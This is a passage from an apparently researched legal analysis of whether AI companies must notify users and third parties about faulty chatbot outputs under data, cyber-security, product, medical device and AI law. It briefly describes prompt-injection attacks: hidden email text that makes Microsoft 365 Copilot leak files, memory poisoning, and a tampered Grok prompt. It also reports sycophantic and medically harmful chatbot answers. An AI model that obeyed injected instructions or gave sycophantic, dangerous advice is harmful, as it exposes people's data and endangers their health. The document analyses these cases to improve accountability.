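The wrong painkiller dose in the previous section is not a breach under any of these laws, because nobody's data was lost, altered or disclosed. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was not a breach either, for the same reason, whatever harm it may have done.

Breach-notification law applies most clearly when a model's answer contains another user's data. It applies whether or not the answer is accurate, and an accurate answer is worse. The person entitled to notice is the one whose data appeared in the answer, although an AI company might first think of notifying the user who read it.

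Prompt injection can also cause a breach if it makes an assistant leak private material. In 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that an email with hidden text could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data from the recipient's files without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. On those facts, the flaw did not cause a breach, so there was no one to notify. If an attacker had used it, the people entitled to notice could have included colleagues and clients whose details were in the files, many of whom had never used Copilot. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes a similar point about transparency, which is that agents affect people beyond their users, such as those who receive their emails, and that identifying and notifying all of them is difficult.

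It is less clear whether poisoning an assistant's memory, as in the "Summarize with AI" attempts that Microsoft found, is a data breach. An assistant's stored notes about its user are personal data, and the GDPR's definition of a breach includes "alteration", so one can reasonably argue that a planted entry qualifies even though nothing leaked. The company could reply that its security worked as designed and the assistant followed a bad instruction, but that is a weak defence if the design let strangers write to a user's memory. If the entry is a breach, the company would have to tell the user only if it created a high risk, as an entry that skewed medical advice might.

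### Whom OpenAI told when data was involved

OpenAI has handled problems with data and problems with advice very differently. On 20 March 2023, it took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Four days later, it explained that the cause was a bug in open-source software that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch stored user data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could remain in a shared connection, and the next person to use that connection might receive it. A server change early on 20 March had made such cancellations much more common.

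The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. OpenAI said it had contacted the affected subscribers. It did not mention contacting people whose chat titles had been shown to strangers, although a title can reveal more than four digits of a card number. OpenAI may have had no record of whose titles were shown to whom. Notifying customers also does not replace reporting a breach to the regulator. Italy's data protection authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the breach to it, and OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

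The second incident began at Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on the website for its API customers. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel's systems. It contained names, email addresses, approximate locations and technical details such as browser type, but no chats, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. The next day OpenAI published an account of the incident, said it was notifying affected organisations and users directly, and warned them to watch for phishing messages, which could use the stolen details to look genuine.

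The notices about Mixpanel probably went further than Article 34 required, since names and email addresses seldom create a high risk by themselves. Bad advice about medication is much more dangerous than a leaked email address, yet OpenAI is not known to have sent any such notice about the GPT-4o update seven months earlier. In the Mixpanel case, it had a list of the people affected, an established legal category for the problem and a familiar kind of email to send. This suggests that AI companies stay silent about bad advice more because no comparable law or habit leads them to send notices than because notices are impractical.

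### False statements about a named person

Article 19 of the GDPR comes closer to requiring a correction of the answer itself. A controller that corrects or erases someone's personal data at their request must tell each recipient of the data about the change, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For example, a credit agency that deletes the record of a debt a person never owed has to tell the banks that received the record. Does a company whose model has said something false about a named person have to tell the users who read it?

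Two complaints from the Austrian privacy group noyb show how the question could arise. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block the information but not correct it. In 2025 the group filed a complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The answer mixed true details about his family and home town with the false claim that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for 21 years. Both complaints were about accuracy, not Article 19. Holmen had asked for the answer himself, so there may have been nobody else to tell. The question could arise if, for example, 40 of his neighbours and potential employers had asked about him and got the same answer.

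The argument that OpenAI would have to tell them is fairly straightforward. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, or there would be no right to correct it. The GDPR defines a recipient as any person or body to whom someone discloses personal data, which seems to include a user who reads it on a screen. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the EU held that people can normally demand the actual identities of those who received their data, citing Article 19 in support.

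Article 19 applies when a company corrects data, erases it or restricts its use. OpenAI could object, among other things, that it corrected nothing and only stopped the model from discussing Holmen, but that block has much the same effect as erasure or restriction. It would be odd if a company could avoid telling recipients because it was unable to fix its own model.

A better objection, which applies only to the language model itself, is that there may be no record to correct, because the model generates the sentence about Holmen afresh each time and doesn't keep a file on him containing the word "murderer". The 40 saved conversations are records, stored as ordinary text on the company's servers and each linked to an account.

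The company might then argue that those conversations are accurate records of what the model wrote. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts, the same court held that whether data is accurate depends on why it was collected. A candidate can't later have his wrong answers corrected as inaccurate data, because the script exists to show what he knew. A chat history is partly a record too, but people keep it mainly to use the information in it, and for that purpose an invented murder conviction is plainly inaccurate.

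A company that removes a serious falsehood about someone at their request should probably tell the users it can identify as having received it. The exception for disproportionate effort would excuse it from tracing everyone who saw a wrong birth date. This reading appears untested, however. Article 19 also creates a complication, because it entitles the person to learn who the recipients were if they ask. If Holmen asked, OpenAI would have to tell him which of his neighbours had asked a chatbot about him.

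A correction also matters only if someone believed the falsehood. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in 2025 against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the claim had not believed it. The defamation ruling has no bearing on the GDPR, but it shows why a company should find out who received a false statement before deciding how it harmed the person it describes. Article 19 doesn't apply to the user who was given the wrong painkiller dose, because that answer isn't about a person.

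### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It can require notice to users even when no personal data is involved. Most of it takes effect in December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the market.

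An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident triggers these duties. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines the first as a weakness that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission. Under Article 14, reproduced in Prighter's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, an incident is severe if it harms or could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code run. The manufacturer must send an early warning to ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours, and a fuller report within 72 hours.

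Article 14(8) also requires the manufacturer to inform "the impacted users", and where appropriate all users, about the vulnerability or incident and any steps they can take to limit its effects. Unlike the GDPR's duty, this one applies even when the risk is not high. If the manufacturer fails to tell users in time, the national team may do so. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues) notes that these messages have no strict deadline or required format. But breaches of the reporting duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

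Under the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, Freshfields reports, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has compromised the product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that this test follows the guidelines on GDPR breaches, so one investigation can start the reporting deadlines under both laws. Before that point, the company must immediately assess any tip it receives, for example from a customer, a journalist or its own monitoring, according to the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). For a chatbot, one screenshot of a strange answer would rarely be enough to make the company aware, but it would be aware if engineers reproduced the attack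 and found a stranger's instructions in the logs.

The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Orrick describes the guidance as adopted, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* says formal adoption must wait until all the translations are ready.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots and agents

Whether software counts as a product depends largely on where it runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance treats an app installed on a phone as a product, but not a web application used only through a browser, unless it supports a product's functions. A company's remote servers count as part of a product if the company designed their software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without them. CMS gives the example of a cloud service that lets people control a smart thermostat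 from an app.

ChatGPT's phone app can do very little without OpenAI's model, and OpenAI designed both, so the hosted model is very probably part of a product under the CRA. Someone who opens the same model in a browser is using a remote service, which the CRA does not count as a product on its own. If an attacker manipulated the model's answers in both, OpenAI would clearly have a duty to inform app users, but it is doubtful whether that duty would extend to browser users. There is no good reason to treat the two groups differently, and a company that notifies app users might as well notify browser users too.

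The same distinction applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A coding agent installed on a laptop, or an assistant that runs as a browser extension, is a product. An agent that runs entirely on the developer's servers and that users reach through a web page generally isn't one.

Different duties may apply to a business that adds another company's model to its own app. The Commission's March draft considers a banking app with a customer-support chat that an outside provider built and runs. The chat isn't part of the bank's product in the way the bank's own servers are, but the bank must treat it like a component and manage the risks. A model that the bank reached through an API would presumably count as a component too. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer must report a flaw in a component if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.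 So the bank could have to tell its customers about an attack on the model, while the developer, as the provider of a remote service, might have no such duty under this law.

The developer may instead come under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services. DLA Piper (2026) identifies NIS2 as the main alternative for cloud services outside the CRA. NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to tell customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents that are likely to disrupt their service. This requirement does not obviously cover an attack that manipulates a chatbot's answers but leaves it running smoothly.

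Even for products within its scope, the CRA covers only security failures. The GPT-4o update would not have qualified, because it involved no attacker and no damage to security. A prompt injection used to steal files probably would qualify. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 came before the duties began, but a similar event in a phone app today might well qualify, because someone would have tampered with one of the product's main functions. The company could argue that a few hours of unwanted political remarks did not impair an "important" function, and neither the Act nor the guidance settles this.

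It is also unclear how much such a notice would help people who have already received manipulated answers. With ordinary software, users usually just install an update or change a password. The wording of Article 14(8) is broader, referring to measures users can take to "mitigate the impact" of an incident. If an attacker has spent a week steering an assistant's financial advice, it would help users most to check the advice they received, and a notice that only told them to update the app would leave that out.

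## Checking product safety and medical device law

Product safety law applies when something a company has sold turns out to be dangerous, even if there was no attacker or data leak. It therefore looks more promising than data and security law for cases such as a chatbot that recommends double the correct dose of a painkiller. But legislators wrote most product safety laws with physical objects in mind, and it is often doubtful whether they cover a model.

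### How a consumer recall reaches people

In the United States, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report dangerous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. This includes products with defects that could create a substantial hazard and products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has one of these problems. If it is unsure, it normally has up to ten working days to investigate.

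This report goes to the regulator and does not itself inform buyers. They usually hear after the company and the Commission agree on a recall, through a press release and through letters or emails to customers the seller can identify. If a company refuses to act, the Commission can hold a hearing and order it to write to everyone it knows received the product. The company often knows very few of these people, because people who buy a toaster in a shop seldom leave an address. Makers of cots and pushchairs must therefore supply a registration card.

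Under Article 35 of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), as consolidated in May (European Union, 2026), businesses must directly notify every affected consumer they can identify, without undue delay. If they collect customers' personal data, they must use it for this purpose. A shop whose loyalty card records purchases must let members leave separate contact details for safety messages. Public notice through websites, social media, shops and the press is for cases where the business can't contact everyone. Unlike the GDPR, Article 35 has no exception for disproportionate effort. It covers safety warnings as well as recalls, so the duty can arise even when consumers don't have to return the product.

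These rules probably didn't apply to the GPT-4o update. If they had, OpenAI's blog posts would not have been enough, because it could have contacted its account holders. The GPSR covers an "item" supplied to consumers, and the US Act covers an "article". A chatbot in a browser doesn't fit either word well, although the GPSR does require businesses to consider whether a product learns and changes when they assess its safety. A talking toy bear with a language model inside is plainly both an item and an article. If it told children to put coins in a socket, its maker would have to warn the parents, even though the defect was in what the bear said. According to the GPSR's recitals, its recall rules also fill gaps in EU laws on particular kinds of product.

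### Corrections, removals and recall classes

Medical device law is a closer match. Regulators have long treated some software as a medical device, and many medical devices produce only information, as chatbots do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes between removing a faulty device and correcting it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 806* (2024), a removal means physically taking the device from where people use it to another place, such as sending a pump back to the factory for repair. A correction means repairing, modifying, adjusting, relabelling, destroying or inspecting the device where it is, such as installing new software on a pump at the bedside. Either can be a recall, so a recalled device isn't always returned. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, manufacturers usually carry out recalls voluntarily, and the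 agency rarely orders one.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the danger involved:

- Class I means a reasonable probability that using the device will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II means that it may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or that serious harm is possible but unlikely.
- Class III means that it is not likely to cause any harm to health.

A manufacturer must report a correction or removal to the FDA within ten working days of starting it, if the purpose was to reduce a risk to health. When the agency issued the rule in the Federal Register (1997), it matched "risk to health" to recall classes I and II. A manufacturer need not report a class III correction but must keep a record of it, including the reason for not reporting. The rule also lets a manufacturer state that its report is not an admission that the device caused a death or serious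 injury. This is sensible because a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has a reason to describe the problem as minor.

The FDA enforces these rules. In FDA's *Corrections & Removals*, the agency instructs inspectors to sample a manufacturer's files and check that its reports were complete and on time. Devine reproduces a warning letter to a company that made remote patient monitors and had failed to report a correction. The agency's example begins with a customer's complaint in June 2015 that a monitor had locked up.

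### Who hears about a faulty device

Reporting to the FDA doesn't notify patients. In a voluntary recall, the manufacturer writes to its customers, usually hospitals, clinics and distributors, and asks them to pass the message on. Patients may then hear from their doctor.

Section 518(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order notification about a device if it finds that the device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, that notification is necessary to eliminate the risk, and that no more practicable means is available. The notice goes to health professionals and anyone else who should receive it. This must include the individuals at risk, unless the FDA decides that telling them directly would endanger their health more than not telling them. In that case, the health professionals who treated them must inform them. The FDA used this power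 against Philips in March 2022 after concluding that the company's efforts to inform people about a recall were inadequate. Philips had recalled breathing machines nine months earlier because their foam could break down and patients could inhale it.

The EU calls the equivalent message a field safety notice. Under its Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer that acts to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident must inform the device's users, both professionals and lay people, without delay. Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer first shows a draft to the national authority. EU guidance also covers indirect harm, where a wrong result leads someone to make a bad medical decision. Much of the harm a chatbot could do to someone's health would be indirect in this way.

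### Two years of missed heart alerts

Another Philips case shows how the system handles software that runs remotely. Philips runs a service in which people with suspected heart-rhythm problems wear a monitor at home that sends recordings to a central system. That system passes worrying recordings to technicians, who alert the patient's clinic when necessary. Between July 2022 and July 2024, a software error kept some recordings from reaching the technicians. The FDA classified the recall as class I and listed 109 reported injuries and two deaths.

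Philips could correct the software without asking patients to return anything. But the correction could not help someone whose dangerous heart rhythm had gone unreported in 2023, so the company also wrote to the clinics in December 2024. The letters came about five months after the last affected recordings, which is a long delay for a patient with an unreported arrhythmia. The case is very close to an output fault in a hosted model, because the defect had known dates, the company could fix it centrally, and the harm came from past results, in this case missing ones.

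Recalls of AI-enabled devices are fairly common. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 such devices had a total of 182 recalls, an average of about three each. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. In a later study of 903 devices, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that those with missing information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Incorrect use was associated with a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, although the 95% credible interval, from 0.97 to 10.71, is consistent with no effect. These recall counts don't show how many patients heard about a recall.

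### Whether a model update is a correction

If a general chatbot were a medical device, two changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT would fit the definition of a correction, because each modified the product without moving it. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April 2025 and then restored the previous model.

Whether OpenAI had to report them would then depend on why it acted. The FDA treats a change that only improves an already sound device as an enhancement, not a recall. OpenAI could have argued that it was only fixing an irritating personality. But the company had acknowledged concerns about mental health, which suggests at least a class II risk, so the report would have been due by Friday 9 May and a silent rollback would have broken the rules.

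The table applies the same categories to four changes, all on the assumption that the chatbot is a device.

| Change to the model | Category | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| A new version writes clearer summaries | Enhancement | No recall report or notice |
| A fix stops harmless formatting errors in test results | Class III correction, if it is a recall at all | Keep a record and the reason for not reporting |
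| A rollback stops the model from encouraging people to give up medication | Class I or II correction | Report within ten working days and tell users as part of the recall |
| A fix stops the model from doubling painkiller doses | Class I or II correction | The same |

The FDA also lets makers of AI-enabled devices agree on some future updates with it in advance, so they don't need new approval for each one. A company would still have to report an update it made to reduce a health risk.

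In a Part 806 report, the manufacturer has to list everyone it supplied with the device, with their addresses and telephone numbers. This is reasonable when the device went to 40 hospitals, but it would be absurd to require the same of an AI company with 500 million weekly users. The company could still be expected to know which accounts used the faulty version.

### Which health chatbots are devices

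General chatbots largely fall outside these rules because whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. In the US, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, subject to some exclusions. The EU uses a similar test and judges the intended purpose by the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. The UK's medicines regulator wrote in 2023 that a language model is likely to be a device if its developer adapts it for a medical purpose or claims it can be used for one.

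Only some health uses make a chatbot a medical device. Answering general questions about illness does not by itself make it one, and in the US, neither does coaching people on sleep or exercise without reference to a disease. US law also excludes some software that advises doctors, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but that exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. A chatbot sold to patients as a way to diagnose a rash or treat depression would be a device. When an FDA advisory committee discussed such mental health products in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any that used generative AI.

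A company can therefore stay outside device law largely through its choice of words. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for discussing medical records and test results, in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If one model gave the same wrong dose through ChatGPT and through an app marketed for managing patients' medication, only the app's maker would clearly have to report it, even though the danger to the two patients would be identical. A company deciding whether to send notices voluntarily can still use the device categories to judge how serious a fault is, even where they have no legal force.

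### Whether a model or its output is a product

Outside these specialised systems, people harmed by a product can sue. In many US states, product liability is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The duty to warn after sale, from section 10 of the *Restatement*, also applies to sellers of products, so AI companies have good reason to argue that they sell a service.

Character Technologies, which ran the companion app Character.AI, made that argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide. In May 2025 the US District Court (2025) in central Florida held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her complaint mentioned harmful remarks by the chatbot, but also design choices, such as not confirming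 users' ages and giving characters human mannerisms. The court relied partly on a case in which a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, had hit someone. That claim also concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in it.

A wrong dose is information, and US courts have long refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. But the same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products because they are technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be one too. A single strange answer from a chatbot looks more like the encyclopedia. But if a training change makes a model double the dose for nine days, the claim is about that change, which is a design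 decision. Output faults are therefore easier to bring under product law than ordinary errors, though no court has to agree.

The Florida court also let Garcia's failure-to-warn claim proceed. She said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Under Florida law, such a claim fails if the person never read the warning or already knew the risk, but the court did not require her to show at the outset that she had heeded warnings in the past. It also let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, which is relevant to any developer whose model runs inside another company's app.

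*Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling on whether a case could go ahead. The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants seek an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI later settled, and *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had declared bankruptcy by October 2026. Higher courts are therefore unlikely to decide the point in that case.

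California courts have been more reluctant to apply product liability. In litigation over teenagers' use of social media, the California Superior Court held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court declined to extend product liability to the platforms' features. In March 2026, a jury in one of these cases found Meta and YouTube negligent. A company may therefore be liable for negligence even if a court finds that its service is not a product.

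The lawsuits against OpenAI could produce a more direct answer. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge brought a dozen of them together in February and put challenges to the complaints on hold. By late July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In April, a federal judge refused to pause a related wrongful-death suit that includes a strict liability claim. That decision depended on whether the state cases would resolve everything in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*), so it leaves open whether ChatGPT is a product.

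Other kinds of claim don't raise this question. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In Canada, where product liability requires negligence anyway, a tribunal made an airline honour its chatbot's wrong account of company policy. According to Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, the tribunal held that companies must take reasonable care to keep the information on their websites accurate, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

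### The new EU liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly makes software a product. According to its recitals, this includes AI systems and software used over the internet, so whether people use an app or a browser, which matters so much under the Cyber Resilience Act, should not matter here. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. They allow compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not for money lost on bad investment advice.

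The other half is harder because the recitals also exclude information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. In an older case, *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU held that inaccurate advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The columnist had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, but had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

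The better argument is that a chatbot giving a wrong dose differs from the newspaper printing the columnist's mistake. The newspaper only carried the mistake, whereas a chatbot generates the answer itself and is designed to do so. If a software fault makes those answers dangerous, it seems natural to call the software defective. An AI company would say the two cases are the same, and the recital about information gives it a respectable argument. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the point.

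The directive could also make companies more cautious about sending notices. When judging whether a product was defective, courts must consider any recall or other safety intervention, including the company's own. A letter admitting a fault could therefore help its recipients sue. But staying silent also carries legal risk, because people who aren't warned about a dangerous answer may later be injured by it.

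### Advice that people have already followed

A recall works best when the owner still has the dangerous product. The owner of a faulty toaster, for example, can stop using it, and the seller can repair it, replace it or refund the price. Article 37 of the GPSR normally requires sellers to offer at least two of those three remedies. None of them does much for a person who has already acted on a model's bad advice, because the company has usually repaired the model by then, a correct answer may come too late, and users of a free chatbot have no payment to get back.

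Two lawsuits filed in 2026 show how harm can continue outside the product. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. These are unproven claims about individual conversations. But if a fault had given many people such a schedule, a notice could still have helped anyone partway through it. The notice would have had to tell them to call a doctor before changing the dose again, because they could keep following the schedule after they stopped using the chatbot.

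Medical device law defines a correction to include monitoring patients, which makes sense for an implant that is riskier to remove than to leave in. Diagnostic tests resemble advice more than implants do. The recalls that AI Analytics (2026) collected from FDA data include one from April 2026 for a joint-infection test that could give false positives because of contamination. A hospital can throw away its remaining kits, but a patient who has already had a false positive needs someone to review the diagnosis and any treatment that followed.

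## Checking AI laws, regulators' demands and enforcement orders

Data law and product law do not cover most bad advice, so a company should also check the rules written for AI. None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States clearly requires a company to tell users that its model gave them faulty answers. The closest thing to such a requirement is a request from US state attorneys general, who enforce state consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has also made two AI companies write to past customers, but about the companies' advertising rather than particular answers.

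### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and several makers of companion chatbots. They cited deaths, domestic violence and hospital stays for psychosis that news reports had linked to chatbots. In the letter, the Attorneys General (2025) asked for 16 changes and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. The coalition wanted meetings as well, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Some of the changes concern what a company does after a fault:

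- Item 10 asks companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who received potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs.
- Item 3 asks them to recall a product, chatbots included, if they cannot otherwise stop dangerous outputs of this kind. A footnote refers them to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall checklist.
- Item 9 asks them to publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, and gives 24 hours as an example for high-risk ones. It also asks for a public log of incidents and details of any changes to training.

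In item 10, the attorneys general request individual notice, but only for users. A person endangered by someone else's conversations with a chatbot would not be notified. The deaths they list include that of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, in a murder-suicide with her son.

The GPT-4o update influenced the letter. The attorneys general define sycophancy partly in OpenAI's words about that update and cite the company's second blog post.

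Ignoring the letter does not in itself break the law, but the attorneys general argue that existing state laws already require companies to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, avoid unfair or deceptive conduct and protect children's privacy online. They say that companies without adequate safeguards "may" be violating those laws, and that companies remain responsible for monitoring and remedying harmful outputs after release. A court would have to decide whether they are right. Even without a ruling, the letter makes it harder for the 13 companies to claim they didn't know about the danger, which matters under the "knows or should know" condition in section 10 of the *Restatement*.

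### How many notices item 10 would require

The attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and they include anthropomorphic outputs, in which a model presents itself as a person. The definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that tells a lonely man it is blushing because of him and one that gives the wrong date for the Battle of Hastings.

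Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week. Suppose that each of them gets ten factual answers a week and that 5% of answers contain something false (both figures are invented). The chance that a given user receives at least one false answer is

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40*

which comes to about 320 million people every week. For some subjects 5% may be too low. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida's complaint against OpenAI cites an October 2025 study in which chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers on world events, though newer models may do better.

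Item 10 covers only "potentially harmful" outputs, which greatly reduces the number of notices but still leaves too many. If one false answer in a hundred could do harm, the chance of a harmful answer falls to 0.05%, and about 0.5% of users would receive one in any week. OpenAI would still have to notify 4 million people a week, or send roughly 200 million notices a year. It would also have to know which answers were false, and if it could tell that reliably, it could have stopped the model from giving them.

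The attorneys general can hardly have wanted this. A more sensible reading is that a company owes notice once it has detected a fault and can identify who received the faulty outputs. Item 9 supports this reading, because there the attorneys general ask companies to publish their corrective changes when they *detect* such outputs. Item 10 would then apply only to output faults such as those caused by the April 2025 update. But a company could still cite the literal definition to reject the request as unworkable, so the attorneys general should have written a narrower one.

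### What followed the January deadline

No company seems to have published a reply committing it to item 10. Google and Character Technologies did not respond when a reporter asked about the letter, according to The Epoch Times' *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. Ten days after the deadline, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about a different problem, sexual images that Grok was making of people without their consent. The victims were mostly affected third parties. The attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to prevent such images, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026).

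The states then moved from letters to legal action, mostly against OpenAI. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued the company and Sam Altman. On 12 June New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, on behalf of 42 states. Harvey says these states are the coalition that wrote the December letter, and that the subpoena covers sycophancy as well as advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. OpenAI said it intended to "engage constructively" with the investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

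In August Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general that its social media platforms were addictive and harmful to children. Colorado's attorney general said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Eight states, five of which had signed the December letter, sued OpenAI on 14 October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. California, which had not signed the letter, sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*).

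Notifying past users does not seem to be a priority in these cases. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida wants penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, among other changes. A court order or settlement could still include notices, as the FTC's settlements with two smaller companies did.

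Company lawyers could also cite the Florida case as a reason to disclose less, because PPC Land reports that the state's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission about GPT-4o's responses. However, the admission came from a public post, so emailing the same facts to the people affected would have given Florida little more to quote. The lawyers' argument is stronger where a company has disclosed nothing, although a state could later present that silence as deception.

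### Whom AI statutes require companies to tell

Legislators in Europe and the United States have required AI companies to report some kinds of failure. The table shows who receives the information.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who hears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | A high-risk system does not meet the Act's requirements | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers; also the authorities if the system presents a risk | Immediately |
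| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest incidents |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | A state oversight office | 72 hours |
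| Illinois SB 315 | A critical safety incident | The state's emergency management agency | 72 hours |

None of these laws requires the company to contact the person who received a faulty output, or a third party harmed by one. Article 20 comes closest, because it requires developers to inform deployers. If a hospital uses a high-risk system to decide which emergency patients to see first, and the developer discovers that it has been ranking some of them too low, the developer must tell the hospital, which can then find the patients. But Article 20 does not oblige the hospital to tell them. The Act also defines a deployer as someone who uses a system professionally, which excludes people who use one for personal purposes.

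The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which applies to AI systems under the Act, lets a national authority order a company to alert end users at risk. A report under Article 73 could therefore lead to individual notices, but only if the authority decides they are necessary.

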